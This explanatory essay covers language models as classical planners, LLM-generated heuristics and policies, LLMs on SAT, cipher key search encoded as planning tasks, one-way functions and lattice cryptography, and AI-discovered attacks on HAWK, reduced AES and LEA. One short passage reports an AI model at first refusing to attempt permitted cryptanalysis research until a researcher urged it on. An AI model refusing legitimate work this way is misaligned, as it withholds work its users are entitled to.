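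The result that finding a reformulation is hard also concerns the worst case, and ALPINE built useful hierarchies for several domains in seconds. The effort of finding a reformulation also matters less when it serves a whole domain. Someone had to discover the recursive method for Hanoi, but it works for any number of disks. Similarly, a language model can save work by writing one heuristic for a whole domain.

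## Language models on competition tasks

A language model can either write a plan itself or write a program that finds plans for a whole domain. Between 2022 and 2024, several influential studies concluded that language models could not reliably write plans even for simple tasks. In 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues published PlanBench, which became a common test. Its blocks-world tasks have at most five blocks, which can form only 501 arrangements, and no shortest plan has more than 16 steps. The models of that time could not solve them reliably, and they failed almost completely when researchers replaced names such as "stack" with meaningless ones. Critics concluded that the models matched familiar patterns of text without working out what each action would do. Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor further training on planning examples changed this conclusion.

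Those results come from models that are now several generations old. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, November 2025) reported that newer models compete with the best planners on much larger tasks. A later version of the study added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026.

### A test on 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, so that no model could have seen the tasks in training. The domains are the blocks world; Sokoban; Miconic, where an elevator carries passengers; Rovers, where planetary vehicles collect samples and send data; Transport, where vehicles deliver packages; Childsnack, where a kitchen makes sandwiches for children, some with allergies; Floortile, where robots paint a pattern on floor tiles; and Spanner, where a worker collects spanners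 on the way to a gate and tightens nuts there. The largest tasks have 477 blocks, 470 elevator passengers or 78 Sokoban boxes.

Each model received the domain and the task in PDDL, the standard input language of planners, along with two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes to avoid. It had one attempt per task and could not use tools. A separate program, VAL, checked every plan. The planners were LAMA and two winners of the 2023 competition, Scorpion Maidu and DecStar. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks per domain each system solved, with results for randomly renamed tasks in brackets.

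| Domain | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 (12) | 34 (31) |
| Childsnack | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 (33) | 44 (40) |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 (3) | 25 (18) |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 (28) | 36 (35) |
| Rovers | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 (10) | 16 (15) |
| Sokoban | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 (7) | 15 (14) |
| Spanner | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 (38) | 45 (44) |
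| Transport | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 (21) | 30 (34) |
| Total of 360 | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 (152) | 245 (231) |

Older models did far worse. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 157 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 233. Several of the valid plans have more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote a 1,729-step plan for a Miconic task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu depends on the choice of domains. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. Running all three planners on every task would solve at least 253, the sum of the best planner's score in each domain. With one attempt per task, chance also affects the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with the real ones, though the random names should not have helped. The results support the claim that the best models are competitive with planners on these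 tasks, but do not establish which is better.

### Easy domains and hard ones

Sokoban is the only one of the eight domains without a known polynomial-time method for finding a plan. The models did worse than the planners there, but they trailed by the most in Rovers, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 tasks and LAMA solved 34. Rovers is easy in theory, so worst-case hardness does not explain where the models fall behind.

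Miconic is easier still, since the elevator can carry the passengers one at a time. All three planners solved every Miconic task, but Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on nine. With 470 passengers, this method takes up to 1,880 actions, four per passenger. Some of the failures may therefore come from the length of the answer, as in the dispute over Tower of Hanoi, but Corrêa and colleagues did not test this explanation.

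Compared with the planners, the models did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions many times. In the blocks world, Gemini's visible reasoning shows that it often uses the simple method of putting every block on the table first. The model may have learned this method from its training data, but applying it still requires keeping track of hundreds of blocks.

### Tasks with random names

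To test how much the models rely on the meaning of words, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name of an action, object or relation with a random string. Planners treat names as arbitrary labels, so their scores stay the same. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks, DeepSeek-R1 solved two-fifths fewer, and GPT-4.1 solved none, down from 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer, but it wrote much more reasoning and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

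Random names do not hide the structure of a domain, so a model may recognise a familiar domain from its actions alone. Corrêa and colleagues looked for signs of this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning. The model consistently identified the blocks world, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, for instance from the fact that an agent was pushing things around a grid. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

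The model solved seven fewer tasks in both groups of domains, falling from 141 to 134 in the four it did not identify and from 104 to 97 in the four it did. If it depended on recognising the domain, it should have lost more tasks in the first group. This is good evidence that the model can plan from the formal description, but it does not rule out help from memory, because a model might apply a familiar method without naming the domain.

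### Costs, guarantees and open questions

The planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, over 100 times the planners' memory limit. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners, even when they solve as many tasks. The scores therefore compare the approaches under their usual conditions, not with equal resources.

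A language model also gives no guarantee that its plan is valid or that it will find a plan when one exists. Checking a plan takes little computation, so VAL can catch invalid plans, and an agent could run the same check before acting. But when a model fails to produce a valid plan, one may still exist. A planner can prove that no plan exists by searching every reachable state without finding a goal state.

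The study counts only valid plans, so it does not test whether models can recognise unsolvable tasks. It also does not test optimal planning, where Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage. It includes models from only three companies and none newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores rose quickly from one generation to the next, so the results probably understate what the best current models can do. The study also banned tools, which makes it a poor guide to agents that can run code, since they could run Scorpion Maidu or write their own programs.

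### Heuristics written by language models

The same three researchers had earlier asked language models to write a heuristic, a Python function that estimates the distance to the goal in a given domain (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*). The prompt contained the domain description, a small and a large example task, and heuristics for two other domains. Each model wrote 25 candidates per domain. The researchers ran every candidate on 99 training tasks, with five minutes per task, and kept the one that solved the most. They then used it in a greedy search on 90 new tasks from each of eight domains.

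The test tasks were much larger than the training tasks. Blocks-world tasks had at most 29 blocks in training and up to 488 in the test. In Sokoban, the maximum number of boxes rose from 4 to 79.

Pyperplan, a slow planner written in Python for teaching, solved 373 of the 720 test tasks with heuristics written by DeepSeek-R1, 243 with FF's heuristic and 120 with no heuristic. Fast Downward, a much faster planner, solved 295 with FF's heuristic and 324 with the best of the other traditional heuristics. A machine-learning method that learned a heuristic from solved tasks in each domain solved 371.

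DeepSeek-R1's heuristic for the blocks world is simple. For each block in the wrong place, it adds two actions for that block and two for every block above it. Suppose C stands on B and B on A, and the goal is the same tower in reverse order. The heuristic gives 6 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, so its estimate is 12, though six actions are enough. Along the shortest plan its values are

12, 7, 6, 3, 2, 1, 0.

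The estimate starts at twice the correct value but falls with every action, which is enough for a greedy search. The heuristic can still mislead the search. In the earlier example where the robot arm holds C and must first put it down, the estimate rises from 3 to 4, as h+ does. But it is quick to compute, and a planner using it solved 66 blocks-world tasks, compared with 24 when the same planner used FF's heuristic.

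In Spanner, the worker can walk only towards the gate and can use each spanner only once. Walking past a spanner that a nut will need leads to a dead end. The delete relaxation does not detect these dead ends, because a used spanner stays usable in the relaxed task, so one is enough for all the nuts. Every traditional heuristic in the comparison solved 30 Spanner tasks, and the model's heuristic solved 70. The model's heuristic assigns a different spanner to each loose nut and adds a million to the estimate for each nut without one, so the search avoids the dead ends.

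The gains were much smaller in other domains. In Sokoban, the search solved 30 tasks with the generated heuristic, 31 with the FF heuristic, and 24 without a heuristic. In Floortile, it solved only 4 with the generated heuristic and 10 with the FF heuristic.

A faulty heuristic can slow the search but cannot produce an invalid plan, because the search applies only legal actions and stops only at the goal. The model's errors therefore matter less than they would if the model wrote the plan itself. About 8.5% of DeepSeek-R1's heuristics crashed on every training task, and the selection step discarded them.

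### Spreading the cost over many tasks

The 25 DeepSeek-R1 heuristics for one domain cost about 77 cents to generate. Let D be the cost of writing and selecting a program, and s the cost of running it on one task. For N tasks, the average cost per task is

D/N + s.

The 77 cents come to less than one cent per task over the 90 test tasks in a domain, and less than a hundredth of a cent per task over 10,000 tasks. These figures exclude the processor time for testing the candidates. If a model instead writes each plan itself at a cost of L per task, and L is larger than s, the program is cheaper once N exceeds D/(L − s).

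The calculation holds only if the program helps with later tasks. In the blocks world, the model has to infer only once that blocks on top of a misplaced block must move first, and the program can apply this to every tower. Sokoban levels have less in common, and a search using the heuristic from the 25 attempts solved only six more tasks than a search without one.

### Policies that do not search

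A policy is a program that looks at the current state and chooses the next action. A policy that always chooses well needs no search. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini models write policies for ten competition domains. Each model wrote ten policies per domain, and the researchers kept the one that did best on ten small training tasks. If a policy chose an inapplicable action, their system picked an applicable one at random. Any plan that reached the goal was therefore valid, but a policy could also run forever without reaching it.

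The models also wrote heuristics in the same way. The table compares the policies, a greedy search with the generated heuristics, and LAMA by how many of the 90 test tasks in each domain each one solved, with a limit of 30 minutes per task.

| Domain | Policy | Generated heuristic | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 90 | 33 | 61 |
| Childsnack | 11 | 15 | 35 |
| Ferry (a boat carries cars) | 90 | 59 | 68 |
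| Floortile | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Miconic | 90 | 63 | 90 |
| Rovers | 12 | 32 | 67 |
| Satellite | 90 | 60 | 89 |
| Sokoban | 0 | 32 | 40 |
| Spanner | 90 | 46 | 30 |
| Transport | 90 | 55 | 66 |
| Total of 900 | 563 | 397 | 557 |

The policies solved every task in six domains but only 23 of the 360 tasks in the other four. Chen and colleagues also built a combined version that used the training tasks to decide, for each domain, whether to run the policy alone or a search guided by both the policy and the heuristic. It solved 630 tasks, 73 more than LAMA.

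All six domains have a simple method that works for any number of objects, such as delivering one package at a time. A policy can carry out this method with almost no computation per step, so a program can handle hundreds of blocks in a domain where a search may fail. No such method is known for Sokoban. But Chen and colleagues consider Childsnack, Floortile and Rovers tractable too, so the policies' failures there show only that the models did not find a good method.

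Newer models may do better. When writing plans directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 Childsnack tasks and 25 of 45 Floortile tasks. In Miconic and Transport, however, the policies solved every task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed nine and 15 respectively. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks, though of similar size. It still suggests that when a model has a method, writing it as a program works better than having the model carry out thousands of steps itself.

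The policies often produced poor plans. Some Transport plans were up to 100 times as costly as LAMA's, partly because the policy sometimes chose random actions that undid earlier ones. Chen and colleagues also replaced all names with symbols such as "p2" and "o1". The new policies still solved every task in Ferry, Miconic and Spanner, but solved far fewer in the blocks world and Satellite. The generated heuristics did better with symbols in three domains and worse in two, which the researchers could not explain.

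### Random satisfiability problems

In the competition domains, a model can use a method it knows or discovers. Random 3-SAT formulas near the phase transition have no comparable method, so they better test whether general capability helps when a task has little structure to exploit.

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025; a revision of *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, 2024) tested language models on random formulas with at most ten variables. One version presented the formula as a puzzle about ordering food, in which each variable was a dish and each clause was a guest. A guest was satisfied if the order included a dish they liked or left out one they disliked. The model had to find an order that satisfied everyone, or answer that none existed.

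GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on formulas with few or many clauses, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the transition. They also did better on formulas with many satisfying assignments, where a guess is more likely to work. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate near the transition than the others were away from it, and the number of satisfying assignments had little effect on its accuracy. Like a SAT solver, it set a variable, worked out what followed, and went back to an earlier choice when it reached a contradiction. But it sometimes missed a clause or stopped before trying all the possibilities.

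These errors have little to do with computational hardness, because ten variables have only 1,024 assignments and a simple program can try them all instantly. The experiment shows that general training can teach a model to search, and that searching helps when guessing doesn't. It cannot show how far this ability extends to larger formulas.

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on more than 2,700 larger formulas. Many models tended to call every formula satisfiable. Below the transition this answer is nearly always right, so they could score well without solving anything. Zhang and colleagues therefore built pairs of almost identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only when a model classified both correctly, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

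GPT-5 did well on small formulas and worse as they grew, and the researchers describe the models' ability as very limited above 25 variables. In 2-SAT, where each clause has two literals, GPT-5, o1 and a DeepSeek reasoning model still did very well with more than 50 variables. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for 3-SAT, but one exists for 2-SAT. This fits the idea that models do well when a short procedure is enough and struggle when they need a long search. However, 25 variables are very few for a SAT solver, so the models fail on formulas that are still easy for other programs.

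A model's decline near the transition may also be a reaction to the number of clauses per variable, which changes there along with the formula's difficulty. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, built unsatisfiable formulas to separate the two. Each describes a network whose connections must obey rules about odd and even numbers that cannot all be satisfied at once. If the network is shaped like a ladder, there is a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. If it is a highly connected network called an expander, every proof of the kind that SAT solvers produce is exponentially long. Both types of formula have almost the same number of clauses per variable.

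At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose ran into a median of 117 contradictions on the ladder formulas and 5,550 on the expander formulas. The accuracy of three open-weight language models did not consistently follow this difference. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 were 20 and 17 percentage points more accurate on the ladders than on the expanders, but Llama 4 was 32 points less accurate. On another set of unsatisfiable formulas, Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 100% to 7% when Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, though neither change affects the logic. The models gave verdicts without proofs, and many of their answers may have been guesses, so their failures on hard formulas are weak evidence that they failed because of the hardness.

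A model that carries out a real search in its reasoning faces the same difficulty as a solver. If it needed as many contradictions as Glucose on the expander formulas and spent 20 tokens on each, it would write 111,000 tokens, well beyond the limit that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached on some planning tasks. An agent can avoid writing out the search by passing the formula to a solver. Hazra and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo did much better on the food puzzles when it translated them into formulas for the solver MiniSat than when it tried to solve them itself. Choosing the right tool helps such an agent, but on a random formula it can still do no more than the solver. These experiments could not have shown a model outperforming SAT solvers, because the researchers used solvers to determine the correct answers.

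## Planning tasks that require breaking a cipher

Random formulas are of little use as tests once they are too hard for existing solvers, because nobody knows the correct answer. With a cipher, the author of a task knows the answer in advance. A cipher uses a secret key to turn a message into scrambled text, called the ciphertext. Whoever picks the key can compute the ciphertext at once, but someone who has only the message and the ciphertext must search for the key. That search can be written as an ordinary STRIPS task whose plan contains the key.

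### A cipher with three key bits

Take a toy cipher with key bits a, b and c. For one fixed message, it computes an intermediate bit u and two output bits, y1 and y2:

u = a AND b
y1 = u XOR c
y2 = b XOR c

AND gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. Suppose the known output is y1 = 1 and y2 = 0.

In the planning task, each key bit has three facts ("unset", "0" and "1"), and each computed bit has two. At the start, the three key bits are unset and no other fact is true. The table shows four of the actions.

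| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| set a to 0 | a unset | a = 0 | a unset |
| set a to 1 | a unset | a = 1 | a unset |
| compute u from 0 and 1 | a = 0, b = 1 | u = 0 | nothing |
| compute u from 1 and 1 | a = 1, b = 1 | u = 1 | nothing |

Like a, bits b and c each have two actions that set their value. Each of the three gates has four actions, one for each pair of input values. In total, the task has 18 actions and 15 facts. The goal is "y1 = 1" and "y2 = 0".

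| Key (a, b, c) | u | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the key 0, 1, 1 gives the required output. The six-action plan sets the three bits and then computes u, y1 and y2.

The same construction works for a real cipher. Suppose the key has 128 bits and the circuit has 30,000 gates with two inputs each. The task then has 256 + 120,000 = 120,256 actions, and its shortest plan has 30,128 steps, one for each key bit and one for each gate. A computer can check such a plan in a fraction of a second. The planner has to choose only the 128 key bits, because they determine the result of every gate.

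If the cipher's output also has 128 bits, about one wrong key on average will give the same output as the right one. To make the plan reveal the actual key, an author can add a second message and its ciphertext to the task, since it is extremely unlikely that any wrong key will match both pairs.

### Relaxed plans set the same bit twice

The delete relaxation never makes "unset" false, so a relaxed plan can set the same bit to both 0 and 1. Suppose the planner has set a to 1 and b to 0, which makes u equal to 0. It now needs c = 1 to get y1 right and c = 0 to get y2 right. No real plan can do both, but a relaxed plan can, so the planner does not detect the dead end.

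A good cipher mixes every key bit into every output bit, so in the relaxation, one unset key bit usually lets every output bit take both values. A planner could set 127 of 128 key bits, many of them wrongly, and still find a relaxed plan.

The exact length of the shortest relaxed plan, h+, would distinguish right choices from wrong ones, because using both values of a bit takes an extra action. In the toy task, h+ is 5 after the correct choice a = 0 and 6 after a = 1. But anyone who could compute h+ quickly could find the key of any cipher by testing one bit at a time, so computing h+ on these tasks is as hard as breaking the cipher.

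FF saves time by picking among options that look equally near, without checking whether they fit together. After a = 0, the four possible sets of picks give relaxed plans of 5, 6, 6 and 7 actions. After a = 1, all four give 6. FF therefore ranks the correct bit higher in only one case out of four.

A SAT solver does better on the toy example. From y2 = 0 it infers that b and c are equal. If both were 0, y1 would be 0, so both must be 1. Then u must be 0, and so must a. Designers of real ciphers repeat the mixing over many rounds so that a solver can't make useful inferences like these until it has guessed most of the key.

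### The number of keys

A 128-bit key has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values. A machine that tries a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. A billion such machines would need about 11 billion years, and would find the right key in half that time on average. Each extra key bit doubles the search but adds only a few gates and one action to set the bit to the plan.

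This count applies only to attackers who try keys one by one. An attacker might find the key much faster by exploiting a regularity in the cipher, and nobody has proved this impossible for any cipher that protects long messages with a short key. Cryptographers have defined precisely what would have to be true for a cipher to rule out such attacks.

### One-way functions

For a fixed message, a cipher is a function f that takes a key x and gives an output f(x). A function f is one-way if some algorithm computes it in polynomial time and if, for every randomised algorithm M that runs in time polynomial in n, the probability

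Pr[M(n, f(x)) = x′ and f(x′) = f(x)]

is negligible when x is a random string of n bits. "Negligible" means that for every constant c, the probability is below 1/n^c once n is large enough. For example, 2^(−n) is negligible, but 1/n^100 is not.

The function f is easy to compute, but every efficient algorithm, even a randomized one, almost always fails to find an input that gives a randomly generated output. Any input with the right output counts as success.

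The definition describes what happens as n grows, so it does not apply to a cipher with a fixed key length. A single planning task has no complexity class for the same reason. For a cipher such as AES-128, the version of the Advanced Encryption Standard with a 128-bit key, cryptographers instead estimate how many operations the best known attack takes.

One-wayness is a much stronger requirement than NP-hardness. A problem remains NP-hard even if an efficient algorithm solves 99% of its instances, but f is not one-way if an efficient algorithm recovers 1% of random keys at every length, because 1% is not negligible.

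### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) describes five possible worlds that differ in how hard NP problems are and what cryptography is possible. Nobody knows which one we live in.

| World | What is true in it | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something about as good | no secure ciphers with short keys |
| Heuristica | NP has problems that are hard in the worst case, but all are easy on average | as in Algorithmica |
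| Pessiland | some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | as in Algorithmica |
| Minicrypt | one-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | people who already share a key can communicate secretly |
| Cryptomania | public-key cryptography is possible | strangers can also agree on a key over an open line |

Kabanets and Andrews (2011), in *The Five Worlds of Impagliazzo*, explain why there are no one-way functions in Algorithmica, the hypothetical world where P = NP. A one-way function must be easy to compute, so anyone can quickly check whether a guessed input gives a known output. Finding such an input is therefore an NP search problem, which P = NP would make easy.

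A proof that P and NP differ would rule out only the simplest version of Algorithmica. In Heuristica, every planner would fail on some cipher tasks, but picking keys at random would almost never produce one of them. To conclude that ciphers are secure, we would also need a proof that NP's worst-case hardness implies that one-way functions exist.

The usual way to prove such a statement is a reduction. The proof assumes that some program solves most random instances of a problem, then shows how to use that program to solve every SAT formula. The reduction would turn a given formula into random-looking instances of the problem, run the program on them, and use its outputs to determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

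Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that an important type of reduction almost certainly cannot derive one-way functions from P ≠ NP. According to their survey *Average-Case Complexity*, the result covers reductions that are non-adaptive, meaning they fix all their questions before seeing any answer, and that must work with any program that answers well on average. If such a reduction existed, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability that a computer could check quickly, given a modest amount of fixed advice for each formula length. Few complexity theorists believe such proofs exist. The result does not rule out reductions that choose later questions based on earlier answers, or that examine the program's code, so one-way functions might still follow from P ≠ NP, but nobody knows how to prove it.

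### From the hardest lattice to a random one

For some problems, a fast method for random instances can be turned into a fast method for every instance. Suppose we want the number x for which 2^x leaves remainder 9 on division by 11. We pick a random number, say 3, and multiply 9 by 2^3 to get 72, which leaves remainder 6. If a program finds that 2^9 also leaves remainder 6, then x = 9 − 3 = 6. With a large prime in place of 11, a program that solved only 1% of the random questions would solve any given one after about 100 tries. This trick randomises the question but keeps the same prime.

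Miklós Ajtai found a more powerful connection in 1996, using lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in n dimensions, made up of all the whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. The vectors (5, 8) and (8, 13), for example, generate every point with whole-number coordinates. One of these points is (1, 0), which equals 13 × (5, 8) − 8 × (8, 13) and is much shorter than either basis vector. Finding short vectors is easy in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions the best classical methods for general lattices take exponential time.

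Ajtai's random problem starts with a list of random vectors whose entries are remainders modulo a number q. The solver must choose a small whole number for each vector, not all zero, so that the vectors multiplied by their numbers add up to zero modulo q. Ajtai proved that any efficient algorithm with a more than negligible chance of solving this problem could be used to efficiently find fairly short basis vectors in every lattice.

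The proof turns a given lattice into random questions for the solver. It combines the lattice's known vectors at random and records each resulting point's position within a cell of the grid as a list of remainders modulo q. If the points are spread widely enough, these lists look completely random, whatever the lattice. The solver's small numbers then show how to combine the points into a new lattice vector shorter than the ones the procedure started with. Repeating the procedure gives shorter and shorter vectors.

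Ajtai's problem also gives a one-way function if some lattices are hard for every efficient algorithm. The input is a string of bits that selects which of the random vectors to add, and the output is their sum modulo q and the full list of vectors.

In 2005 Oded Regev proved a similar result for learning with errors, a problem more convenient for encryption. Suppose the secret is (2, 5) and q is 11. The product with (3, 4) is 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26, which leaves remainder 4 when divided by 11, but whoever sets the problem adds a small random error and publishes 5. Without the errors, a few such equations would reveal the secret by school algebra. By Regev's theorem, an efficient algorithm for random instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate lattice problems in the worst case.

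Neither Ajtai's nor Regev's theorem bases cryptography on NP-hardness. Finding an exactly shortest lattice vector is NP-hard, at least under randomized reductions, but their theorems concern approximate problems, in which the answer may exceed the optimum by a factor that grows with n. For the corresponding yes-or-no questions about lengths, both "yes" and "no" answers have short, checkable proofs. If these questions were NP-hard, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of its unsatisfiability, so they probably are not.

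The theorems also give less assurance about particular products. ML-KEM, the US standard for agreeing on keys, uses lattices whose extra algebraic structure keeps the keys small. Its designers, who called it Kyber, justified this by saying that the best known attacks did not use the structure. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who criticises the standard, quotes this remark on the cr.yp.to blog (2026). He adds that the designers, in their own documents, call the theorem linking the scheme to the lattice problem "non-tight". Breaking the scheme could therefore take much less computation than solving the lattice problem.

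### Hard tasks with a known solution

A cipher needs hard problems whose answers its user already knows. Impagliazzo illustrates this with a teacher who wants to embarrass the young mathematician Gauss in front of the class. The teacher needs a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose solution he can show the class afterwards. In Pessiland, one of Impagliazzo's five worlds, the teacher can find problems that Gauss cannot solve, but he cannot solve them either. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, calls Pessiland the worst of the five for this reason.

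Random 3-SAT formulas and Rintanen's random planning tasks are generated before a solution is known, and a solver then has to look for one. With a one-way function, the task's author chooses the plan first, by picking the key, and then computes the goal from it.

Choosing the solution first can also make a task easier. Suppose an author picks an assignment for a 3-SAT formula and then adds only random clauses that it satisfies. Each clause has three literals (variables or their negations), and the assignment can't make all three false. In the seven remaining patterns of true and false, 12 of the 21 literals are true, so each literal agrees with the hidden assignment with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2. With 100 clauses per variable, a variable appears about 300 times, and about 171 of these appearances agree with its hidden value. Setting each variable to the value that most of its appearances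 agree with then gets about 99% of the variables right.

This vote is much less reliable near the phase transition, where a variable appears only about 13 times. But the example shows that a hidden solution can leave traces, and a cipher's designers must ensure that no efficient algorithm can use them.

Tasks with hidden solutions make good tests of AI agents because the examiner can score an attack that no other program could carry out. For example, in *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a benchmark that Anthropic built with three universities, an agent studies a cryptographic scheme and writes a program to attack it. A separate controller holds the secrets and responds to the program's permitted queries.

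### Broken schemes and flawed attacks

Nobody has proved that any function is one-way, and such a proof would also show that P and NP differ. Cryptographers trust a scheme because many people have tried to break it and failed, so they can turn out to be wrong.

SIKE was a candidate in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) competition for cryptographic schemes that would withstand quantum computers. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke it in under an hour on a single ordinary computer. According to Interesting Engineering's *Decades-old math theorem cracks US government encryption algorithm*, they used a theorem about gluing elliptic curves together that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Kani said his work had nothing to do with cryptography.

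Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) reports that on 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a paper claiming a new quantum attack on a central lattice problem. Experts studied the proof for more than a week before they found a mistake, according to AQtive Guard's *a close call lattice cryptography safe for now*. The mistake invalidated the attack, and as far as anyone knows, the problem is as hard as it was before.

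RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor in polynomial time, and his method also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography. No existing quantum computer is large enough to do this at the key sizes in use. NIST plans to deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography by 2030, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*

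The 128-bit planning task is less exposed to quantum attack than RSA is, because it needs only a one-way function. Public-key schemes such as RSA also need a mathematical structure that lets strangers agree on a key, and Shor's method exploits that structure. Against a well-designed cipher such as AES, the best general quantum method reduces 2^128 trials to about 2^64 quantum steps, most of which have to run one after another.

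### What AI systems have broken

*Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (March 2026) still held that language models could find mistakes in cryptographic software but could not attack the underlying mathematics. Its evidence included work showing that models cannot simulate the steps of MD5, a function that scrambles data into a short fingerprint. But an attacker with a computer can run MD5 without simulating its steps unaided.

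Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two new mathematical attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that had passed two rounds of expert review in a NIST competition. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. Using this symmetry cut the estimated work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, a factor of about 67 million.

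The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert on lattices and mainly advised on organising the work. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* reports that the attack recovers a key in three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

HAWK's developers withdrew it from the competition the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. The attack still takes exponential time, so doubling the key size would have restored HAWK's security, but the larger keys would have made it much less appealing. Matthew Green points out on his blog Cryptography Engineering (*some notes about anthropics new results*, 2026) that nobody had deployed HAWK and that the attack does not apply to Falcon, a related scheme based on a different problem.

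The other attack was on a version of AES-128 weakened to seven of its ten rounds. Earlier attacks on this version build a large table of intermediate results and look for matches, and one stage requires trying 256 values. The model found a way to label the results that is the same for all 256, which makes the attack 200 to 800 times faster overall. It remains impractical, because the attacker would need the ciphertexts of 2^105 messages of their own choosing.

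At first the model refused to try, on the grounds that such a well-studied cipher had nothing easy to find. It made progress after a researcher told it to look for new ideas. Two researchers then took almost a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct.

Anthropic also reports a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack needed 2^98 pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2^30 messages and under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic announced this result while still studying it. None of these attacks breaks a full cipher in use, so they do not make it practical to solve a planning task that contains all ten rounds of AES-128.

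In October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The model's algorithm solves SAT formulas with n variables and a fixed clause length in time 2 to a power of order

n × log log n / √(log n).

This grows more slowly than n, which the hypothesis had ruled out. OpenAI checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to examine the proof but said that their involvement was not a certification. They had still not given a verdict in early November, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). But Anthropic released its own proof, and two academics posted simpler versions. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026),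 Lance Fortnow had not verified the proof himself but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis is false.

If so, Bäckström and Jonsson's lower bounds on planning time lose their support, since their proofs rely on the hypothesis or its strong form. The bounds may still be true, because a false assumption can have true consequences. This does not affect P ≠ NP or the PSPACE-completeness of planning.

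The algorithm does not make the 128-bit planning task practical to solve. Suppose the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. With 65,536 variables, log log n and √(log n) are both 4, so they cancel, leaving the exponent at n, and the algorithm is no faster than trying every assignment. The exponent falls to n/2 only at about 10^77 variables. A formula for the cipher also needs a variable for every gate, which brings the total to 30,128, so the algorithm would have to cut the exponent from 30,128 to below 128 to beat an attacker who tries every key. Fortnow similarly notes that translating other NP problems into 3-SAT produces too many variables for the algorithm to help.

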